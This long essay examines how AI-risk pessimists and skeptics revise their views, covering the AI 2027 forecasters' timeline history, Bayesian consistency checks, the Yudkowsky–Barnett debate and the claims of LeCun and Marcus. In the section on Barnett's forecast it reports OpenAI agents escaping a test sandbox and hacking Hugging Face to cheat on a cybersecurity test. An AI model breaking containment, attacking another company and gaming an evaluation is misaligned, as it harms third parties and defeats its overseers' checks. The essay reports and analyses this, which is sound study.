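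Dalrymple's case is odd because he became less worried while giving up on global coordination, which most people would count as bad news. His new hope must more than make up for that loss, and it depends on how AI systems will behave when they are much more powerful, which is the question that divides pessimists from skeptics. Loyalty to his earlier work can't easily explain his lower risk estimate, because he had to move away from an agenda he had championed.

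Alex Turner changed his view of one argument for AI risk without saying that the risk was gone. In 2021 he and his colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which proved that in many environments the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power or keeping options open. People cited it as a reason to expect trained AI systems to seek power. Turner later wrote on the forum LessWrong that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper because it might mislead people about what training produces. The mathematics was sound, but a trained system need not follow the best possible strategy for any goal. A correction like this puts a researcher's best-known work at risk, even though it might not change their p(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe.

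Two other researchers who had worked on alignment, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argued in a 2023 essay that AI would be easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. They reasoned that developers can inspect and directly adjust a neural network in ways they can't with a human brain. Their estimate shows that people can work on alignment without being pessimists, but it doesn't show that either researcher changed their mind, because they may have thought the risk was low from the start.

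### Changes that nobody recorded

These cases can't show how often AI researchers change their minds. Scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence survey had made only 17% of their losses of confidence public. If AI researchers disclose changes of mind at the same rate, there are about five private changes for every public one, but the true ratio could be very different.

Some changes of view are never expressed as a new probability estimate. In September 2026, an employee of an AI safety organization wrote in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* that their p(doom) had been between 5% and 15%, but only "in a kind of emotional vibes way". They hadn't really believed the extreme scenarios could happen, and had partly been looking for a position they could tolerate emotionally. A colleague who looked only at the old estimate would have thought this person already took the danger seriously.

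Researchers who stop worrying may leave even less of a trace. A pessimist who becomes alarmed about next year has an urgent reason to tell everyone, while someone who decides the risk is small can take a job in another field. Reporters are also more likely to cover a warning of extinction than a researcher's relief. So although more of the well-known changes of mind have been toward alarm, they are a poor guide to which way opinion in the field is moving. Timelines, at least, have moved in both directions. In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, said that many people had been pushing theirs further out over the past year, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

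Seniority probably made some of these revisions easier. Bengio was 59 and had a professorship and a Turing Award when he published his essay, and Hinton was leaving his job anyway. In Prendergast and Stole's model, established people understate how far their views have moved, but neither man did. The model may not apply to them, or they may have been so secure that a damaged reputation would not hurt them much. A doctoral student who reached the same conclusion then might have lost a supervisor's support or a job offer, and no newspaper would have reported it. To tell whether courage or security explains such revisions, someone would have to follow junior and senior researchers through the same news and regularly ask them in private what they believed.

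## How can one tell a refined view from moved goalposts?

Bengio and Christiano both announced that their views had changed. A researcher is harder to judge when a prediction fails and they keep the conclusion but change the date, the definition or the argument. The change is a refinement if it follows from evidence, the researcher acknowledges it, and the new view is at least as easy to test as the old one. A researcher moves the goalposts by changing what would count against the view after the old test has gone badly, without becoming less confident. Disputes about Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus often depend on this difference, so any test for it should work the same way for pessimists and skeptics.

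### Does the change predict anything new?

Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for telling refinement from moved goalposts. When one prediction fails, scientists usually keep the theory's central claims and adjust the assumptions around them. Lakatos called a series of adjustments progressive if it predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if it only explains away failures afterward.

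In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that spot. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals protected Newton's theory, but astronomers could still test them by looking for the planets, which is how they could find out that Vulcan didn't exist.

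A refined view makes a new prediction that others can test. Suppose a skeptic says that language models can't plan, and a new model then plans well. Replying that this isn't real planning predicts nothing. The skeptic could instead predict that models will plan well only where a computer can check the answer, and that next year's models will still fail at running a small shop. Similarly, if a pessimist expects a model to deceive its testers and it behaves well, the pessimist can say that it is hiding its intentions. That could be true, but it becomes a prediction only when the pessimist names a test that would expose the hiding.

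Lakatos accepted that this test works best in hindsight, because a theory can recover after a long run of failures. He thought people could reasonably stick with a struggling theory as long as they didn't deny its poor record.

### The averaging rule

Probability theory supplies a stricter test. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each of them is. Let *p* be someone's current probability for a claim, and *q* the chance that a test will produce a particular result. Let *p*₁ be the probability they would give the claim after seeing the result, and *p*₀ the probability they would give it if the result failed to appear. Then

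*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀.

A researcher's current p(doom) should equal the average of the values they expect to hold after a test, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If their p(doom) is 40% and a result with a 50% chance of appearing would raise it to 60%, then its absence must lower it to 20%, because 0.40 = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20. A researcher who would treat both outcomes as confirmation, going to 60% with the result and 45% without it, breaks this rule, because those values average 52.5% and their p(doom) should already be there before the test.

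The appearance of a result and its absence don't have to change an estimate by the same amount. If a result has only a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the estimate from 40% to 76%, its absence should lower the estimate only to 36%, since 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.40. A pessimist who lowers their p(doom) slightly in most years and raises it sharply in one may therefore be following the rules of probability.

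In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought it "pretty plausible" that AI would progress unusually fast in 2025. When it didn't, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He also considered an argument that the year's steady progress made automation by 2033 more likely, but decided it didn't outweigh the reasons for lowering his estimates.

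Under the same rule, people shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. Mowshowitz's complaint about forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's November 2026 report follows this logic: "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" Anyone who expected the report to be alarming should have shortened their timelines before reading it.

To tell whether a forecaster has changed their mind, one has to look at their probabilities, because a forecast date can slip even when the view behind it stays the same. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after three years is 0.8³ = 51%, so the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is about three years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still about three years away. Critics may complain that the forecaster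 always puts AGI three years off, but the forecaster's yearly estimate has stayed at 20%.

The critics would still have a point. If five years pass without AGI, that outcome was only 33% likely (0.8⁵) under this forecaster's figure of 20% a year, but 90% likely under a rival's figure of 2% a year. The forecaster ought then to take the rival's figure more seriously.

### Five questions about a changed view

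Lakatos's test and the averaging rule suggest five questions to ask when someone revises a view:

1. Was the old claim specific and dated? If it wasn't, nobody can say whether it failed.
2. Did the evidence point the way the view moved?
3. Did the person's confidence change? If success would have raised it, failure must lower it.
4. Is the new claim as easy to test as the old one?
5. Did the person leave the old claim on record, where others can compare the two?

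Few people publish enough for outsiders to answer all five. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have.

### The forecast history behind "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and his coauthor Eli Lifland did much of the work on the timeline forecasts.

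In January 2026 the two published a history of their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
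| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's oldest figures are rough. In 2018 he put a 30% chance on AI matching human intelligence by 2040, and the 2070 median is a later guess based on that. His November 2020 estimate of 2030 was for a "point of no return", which isn't quite the same as AGI.

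Lifland moved his median five times between 2021 and April 2025, always to an earlier date. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being toward earlier dates would be 1 in 32. Under the averaging rule, this suggests that he was slow to absorb the evidence, although a few approximate medians aren't enough to be sure. He says that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased toward them. The suspicion was reasonable, but it may have kept him from learning more from people who were right about the pace of progress.

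### How a most likely year became a delay

The 2027 in the title was the mode, the single most likely year, not the median. The mode of an AGI forecast usually comes before the median, because the forecast can stretch decades into the future but not into the past. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to AGI arriving by the end of 2026, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years, with no more than 8% on any of them. The mode is 2027. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2029, when it reaches 55%, so the median is 2029. A reporter who heard the mode one year and the median the next would announce a two-year delay, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

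*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) described a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the team's old model had. The change was in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In January 2026, shortly after the model's release, the Guardian and several other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. The Irish Examiner reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034.

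Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the newspapers had compared the year they had previously considered most likely with what the new model produced from median inputs. The articles also presented the results as Kokotajlo's view, but the inputs were Lifland's, which the team's website showed by default. Kokotajlo's own median for coding was late 2029. They wrote to each publication and heard back from one, which denied making any mistake.

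But Kokotajlo's median date for AGI did slip by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's slipped by three to four years. The Irish Examiner also reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a later date. It quoted Kokotajlo's statement that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The team is partly to blame for the confusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new modes very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before the scenario came out. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning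 that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Yet the scenario's introduction called it "our best guess", and the team didn't add a note about modes and medians until November 2025.

Lifland gave a similar explanation in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, saying that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work and that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. That makes the title defensible, but a title is what most people remember, and this scenario reached people as senior as JD Vance, the US vice president, who appeared to refer to it in an interview. The team could also look right whether AGI came in 2027, by pointing to the title, or a few years later, by pointing to their medians.

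Building a scenario from likely steps can also make it too fast. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, and each takes one year with 40% probability, two years with 30% and three years with 30%. If each stage takes its most likely time, the total is two years. The chance of that is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, while the most likely total is four years, at 33%. One reader made this objection to the scenario's use of "mode". Lifland acknowledged on the podcast that always choosing the most likely next event gives a distorted picture, though his concern was that it leaves out too many surprises.

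### Were the revisions refinements?

*AI 2027* made enough dated, numerical predictions for its authors to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start, but they considered that a worse indicator.

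The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The team itself estimated that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI development, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is much easier to verify than uplift, but the uplift prediction still failed, and the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

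During 2026 the team's dates moved earlier again. The table shows their median dates for the automated coder, which they define as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
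| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The dates moved in the direction that most of the evidence supported. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mainly on METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. New models were improving quickly on this measure, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.6, impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of the change in his date came from a personal impression that outsiders can't check.

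A revision can follow the evidence available at the time and still turn out to be a mistake. The delays of 2025 also had reasons, including corrections to the old model, but they look less wise in hindsight. Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected slower progress than occurred.

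The team's confidence is harder to defend. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident because three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive had given similar dates. Kokotajlo called the three methods independent, but he had chosen the inputs for all of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a footnote that its forecasters might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simplified model before choosing some of his inputs.

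Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them badly. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Together, these figures imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. The team had moved its forecasts later the year before, largely because it expected less speedup from AI.

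All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. Their headline was that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

The team returned to 2027, the year in its most famous title, only five days after METR published, whereas the delays of 2025 had taken most of a year. This could suggest that public commitment distorted the team's judgment, but one large surprise justifies a faster reaction than a series of small ones. Kokotajlo also didn't sound pleased to be back at 2027. He wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report with a headline about a former OpenAI researcher changing his story.

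According to the same report, METR's figure for the increase in speed could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. METR also removed from the public version its specific evidence that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons. They kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. Lakatos might have seen this as merely adjusting a theory to fit a failure if it hadn't also produced a bold new prediction. The filtered model's median for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, and the team's simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These dates are close, so they are easier to test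 than the forecasts for the 2030s that they replaced.

Since August, the team has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This made its claims clearer, because the forecasters hadn't previously agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. However, if governments or companies do slow down, nobody will be able to show that the forecast for 2027 was wrong, and the team is itself campaigning for a slowdown. The team could make the forecast easier to test by saying in advance how large a slowdown would have to be to excuse a miss.

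If 2027 passes without either a superhuman AI researcher or a slowdown, the authors should become noticeably less sure of their reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they are 70% confident in it, and that without a slowdown, the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 75% if the reasoning is right and 10% if it is wrong. If none appears, their confidence should fall to (0.7 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 39%. If they moved the date to 2029 and stayed as confident in their reasoning as before, they would be moving the goalposts.

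So far they have kept their old claims public. They also paid a pseudonymous critic, titotal, $500 for finding mistakes in their first timeline model, and conceded that a graph they had posted didn't show the model's typical output. They came closest to moving a goalpost on their prediction of how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked another measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them. A commenter pointed out that they mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One author agreed that, without other information, readers should trust the survey over the team's impressions, and the team left the miss in its grading.

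The record of the team's views on how dangerous AI is is much thinner. When a reader asked how their p(doom) had changed, one author answered that they didn't track it closely, and that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety roughly canceled out. That may well be right, but the team has published no series of dated p(doom) estimates to check this against.

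## Have prominent pessimists and skeptics kept their conclusions by changing their arguments?

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates several times but kept much the same argument. Critics accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of doing the opposite, changing their arguments while still concluding that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the nonprofit that Soares now leads, and has written about the dangers of AI for over twenty years. Skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus face a similar accusation whenever a language model does something they had said it couldn't.

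### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In a 2007 essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. If your mother were inside a burning building and you wished for her to be far from its center, the machine might throw her out, because you never said you wanted her unharmed. People care about so many things that any short list of instructions will leave some out.

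GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did not behave like that machine. It usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who worked on AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI should therefore think AI safety easier than it had before. He said MIRI had described two hard problems: specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and making an AI pursue high scores. The first now looked much easier, he argued, because GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an average person, in text that anyone could read. He said MIRI's staff were now talking as if only the second had ever been hard, though he did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people.

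Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it made this harder. He compared GPT-4's grasp of ethics to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful but wouldn't remove the main obstacle.

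The older texts that Barnett collected support both men.

| Year | Text | Relevant point | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Rob Bensinger of MIRI, "The genie knows, but doesn't care" | An AI could understand what its programmers meant and still follow the flawed goal they had coded | both |
| 2016 | Soares, paper on value learning | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task" | Barnett |
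| 2017 | Soares, talk | The critical work is mostly to design a good process for learning values and to connect the AI's choices to the result | Barnett |
| 2017 | MIRI's technical agenda | Even if an AI can work out the intended goals, its builders must also make it pursue them | Yudkowsky |

Barnett is right that MIRI presented specification as a serious problem of its own. But years before GPT-4, MIRI had also stressed the problem of making an AI care, as Yudkowsky says. So although MIRI changed its emphasis, it didn't invent the second problem to explain away the evidence.

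Some of the dispute was about what "human values" means. MIRI sometimes used the term for what people would want after long, ideal reflection, which nobody can learn by asking GPT-4. Barnett answered that the essay about the burning building concerned ordinary judgments that people already make, and he seems to be right about that essay.

Soares recalled telling people at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. If he remembers correctly, GPT-4's answers gave him no reason to change his mind in 2023. But a reader pointed out that GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so Soares might have already changed his mind before he made the prediction. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues did acknowledge changing his view, because he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science.

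How much MIRI's p(doom) should have fallen depends on how likely it thought the second problem was to be solved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good outcome requires solving both problems, and that MIRI gave the first a 30% chance of being solved and the second 10%. The chance of success would be 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 90%, the chance of success would rise to 9%, and the risk would fall only from 97% to 91%. Someone who gave the second problem a 50% chance would see the risk fall from 85% to 55%. So a pessimist who already thought the second problem close to hopeless can accept Barnett's evidence completely and still sound almost as gloomy as before.

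The argument then depends on whether GPT-4's behavior is evidence about that second problem. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that the model might only predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that good behavior in training carries over to new situations. He adds that this doesn't immediately show that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align. Others discussing his essay disagreed about what would count as evidence. One argued that a better model makes human values easier to point to but does the same for every other goal, so an AI is no more likely to end up with the right one. Another asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts what people want. Unless Yudkowsky's side can say what a model that cared would do differently, good behavior can't count against its view.

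Barnett did make a forecast, writing that he didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically on tasks like the one Soares had described in a 2017 talk. Soares had used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. That looks much like the broom's failure, though the example is imperfect because OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had switched off their usual safeguards. But a model that capable could probably have said, if asked, that OpenAI didn't want it to attack another company. If so, it understood what OpenAI wanted and attacked anyway, which is the failure Yudkowsky says he was worried about all along.

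### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for a general audience. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so end up with systems whose preferences nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, only for people to invent sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost none. MIRI's 2017 agenda used contraceptives to make the same point, so this part of the argument predates the language models they now apply it to.

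Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought that another part of the argument was missing. Yudkowsky's earlier writing relied heavily on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it goes from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can react. The book still says that humanity will get only one try at aligning superintelligence, but Collier found little argument in it for a sudden jump. She accused both authors of failing to update their views. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump because, however slowly AI improves, at some point it becomes able to kill everyone, and methods that worked on weaker systems then have to work the first time on that one.

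Collier's objection is harder to dismiss than Barnett's. Gradual progress gives developers years of experience with systems almost as strong as the dangerous one, which should help at least a little. Anyone who expected a sudden jump and then came to doubt it should therefore have become somewhat less pessimistic. Harms can reply that experience with weaker systems won't carry over, but that further claim needs its own evidence. Since the review, however, many researchers have taken an intelligence explosion more seriously, so the authors may have less reason to argue without one than they did in 2025.

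Marcus, who reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*, had a different complaint. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) praises the book as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of how AI would wipe out humanity unconvincing. He thinks people who predict extinction know almost nothing about war. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted everyone dead would need a way to kill them all, and he has never seen anyone from that camp explain this well.

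*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without being able to predict the moves. It presents its extinction story as one of many possibilities. The comparison has a weakness, since chess players start with equal pieces while an AI would begin without an army or factories of its own. The argument also means that Marcus could show every proposed route to extinction to be impractical without refuting the conclusion. Still, Yudkowsky was making arguments of this kind long before Marcus's review, so he didn't adopt them to escape Marcus's criticism.

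*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date for the catastrophe either, and its title is conditional. A year without a disaster therefore can't refute it, and the decisive test would be to build the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build. IBTimes UK reports that Soares's estimate is above 50%, which may be consistent with the title. If he thought superintelligence was 60% likely to arrive and 95% likely to kill everyone if it did, his overall estimate would be 57%. The record is too vague to show that Yudkowsky and Soares changed what would count as evidence against the book's central claim, because they never specified a test that others could check in advance.

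### Why GPT-5 didn't reassure the worried

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 after heavy publicity, and it disappointed many users. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". For Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a reporter asked 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it whether their views had changed.

Most had lengthened their timelines slightly but remained just as worried about what would happen when dangerous systems arrived. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, said, "Thank God we have more time." Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would be hugely important even if it became possible only sometime in the next 30 years.

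One excuse Philip Tetlock heard from political experts whose predictions had failed was that they were "off on timing," so Russell's and Toner's answers deserve some suspicion. In Russell's case the suspicion is unfounded, because he published his warning in *Human Compatible* in 2019, before the excitement about ChatGPT. Toner's figure of 30 years also lets others judge roughly how far off AGI would have to be before her argument for urgency weakened.

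Short timelines were essential to some people's concern, though. Bengio and Hinton both raised the alarm in 2023 after sharply shortening their own timelines. If the evidence of late 2025 had pushed them back to their old timelines, they would have had good reason to worry less, but a single disappointing product didn't come close to doing that. The interviews also can't show how many people lost interest, because the reporter sought out the movement's biggest names.

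### LeCun and the limits of text

After the summer of 2026, the pressure was on skeptics. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, treated recent reports of AI's destructive power as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. LeCun is an obvious target for such criticism, but he doubts both that language models will lead to human-level AI and that AI will threaten humanity, and the evidence bears on these two doubts differently.

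Some of his claims about language models were specific enough to be proved wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. About a year later, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this.

In talks in 2023, LeCun offered a more general argument. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

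(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong and no error can be undone, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts, which would make long pieces of reasoning practically impossible. The mathematics is correct, but models can notice a mistake and go back, and developers can run many attempts and keep the ones that pass a check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* (Klainerman, 2026) describes as open for close to a century.

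In the spring of 2025, LeCun also said that language models "in their purest form" can't invent new things. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians have learned little from the Navier–Stokes solution. A skeptic might now say that real invention has to bring understanding. That would be a new and harder test, since a proof nobody had found before is new whether or not it is enlightening.

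The words "in their purest form" give LeCun a better defense. The systems that solve these problems have had a lot of training beyond imitating text, and they often work in teams or with software that checks their answers. He included the qualification before the results came in, so he didn't invent it afterward as an excuse. But it also makes his claim much less interesting, because hardly anyone now uses a language model in its purest form.

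LeCun also makes an argument about the physical world. In March 2024, he asked why AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or learn to clear a table in one go like a ten-year-old (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). He attributes this to people learning mostly from their senses. He estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). That is 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text he compares it with, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.

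LeCun's figures vary. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version in which a child sees one megabyte a second and the text would take 400,000 years to read. At the same number of bytes per year of reading, the text comes to about 4.7 × 10¹³ bytes, while a child awake for 16,000 hours would see 5.8 × 10¹³. The fiftyfold advantage almost disappears, yet he concludes just as firmly that training on text alone will "never" produce human-level intelligence. Counting bytes is a crude way to make the point, because most of what an eye sees is unchanged from the second before.

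However, LeCun was making the argument about driving and housework two years before AI's successes in mathematics, so he didn't retreat to it because of them. His question of why machines need so much more practice than children is also still open, and a robot that clears tables after enormous amounts of training wouldn't answer it.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he admits that two things surprised him. He had long advocated self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data, but he had not expected it to succeed mainly with language. He also had not expected a simple form of prediction to work so well for text. In July 2026 he still called large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He had left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict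 what happens in the physical world. He now has a financial and professional stake in this view, but he held it before he founded the company.

LeCun's views on risk have changed less. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so an intelligent machine needn't have it. He told Forlini that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". That response was consistent with his earlier view, since nothing he had said in 2019 ruled out such an accident.

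LeCun also called the incidents "totally preventable", but most accidents are, and that is little comfort if companies keep failing to prevent them. He accused many people in AI safety of having "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. He called Dario Amodei "deluded" and said that Amodei was "totally into" the movement's ideas, although Amodei denies being an adherent. Even if LeCun were right about everyone's motives, that wouldn't show whether their arguments are sound.

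Some of LeCun's specific predictions about language models have proved wrong. He has only partly acknowledged this and has kept his general conclusion about them. His argument about risk has not changed.

### Marcus on what AI can do and what it may do to people

Marcus has published far more lists of AI's failures than LeCun has. In 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. Given a story in which someone pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the person was dead. Later models answered questions like this correctly.

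In 2022 Scott Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 correctly answered many of the questions Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting wrong, and predicted that larger models would get Marcus's newer examples right too. Marcus replied that developers might fix individual mistakes, but new ones of the same kind kept turning up because the systems had no reliable understanding of the world. Both had a point, but the claim that new mistakes will turn up is very hard to refute, since people make mistakes too, and it leaves out how much harder the questions have to be each time.

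Marcus has also made predictions that can fail. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would still be unable to do in 2029. His list had five items:

- follow a film and explain accurately what is going on in it
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot and motive
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
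- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk never took the bet. With three years to go, Marcus's prediction about proofs looks especially likely to fail, since the Navier–Stokes solution came with a computer-checked proof. His predictions about films, novels and code will depend on how strictly people read "accurately", "reliably" and "bug-free". Naming an error rate might have prevented a dispute over these terms in 2029.

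Two months before the offer to Musk, Marcus had published an essay entitled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title was wrong about the next four years, but he made a narrower argument in the essay, that neural networks would need to be combined with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In 2025 he claimed vindication because leading models had begun writing and running computer code while answering questions. He has a point, since he had asked for hybrids when many researchers expected scale to be enough. Yet a neural network that decides when to use a calculator is a weaker hybrid than the one he seemed to have in mind, and if any use of software counts, it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

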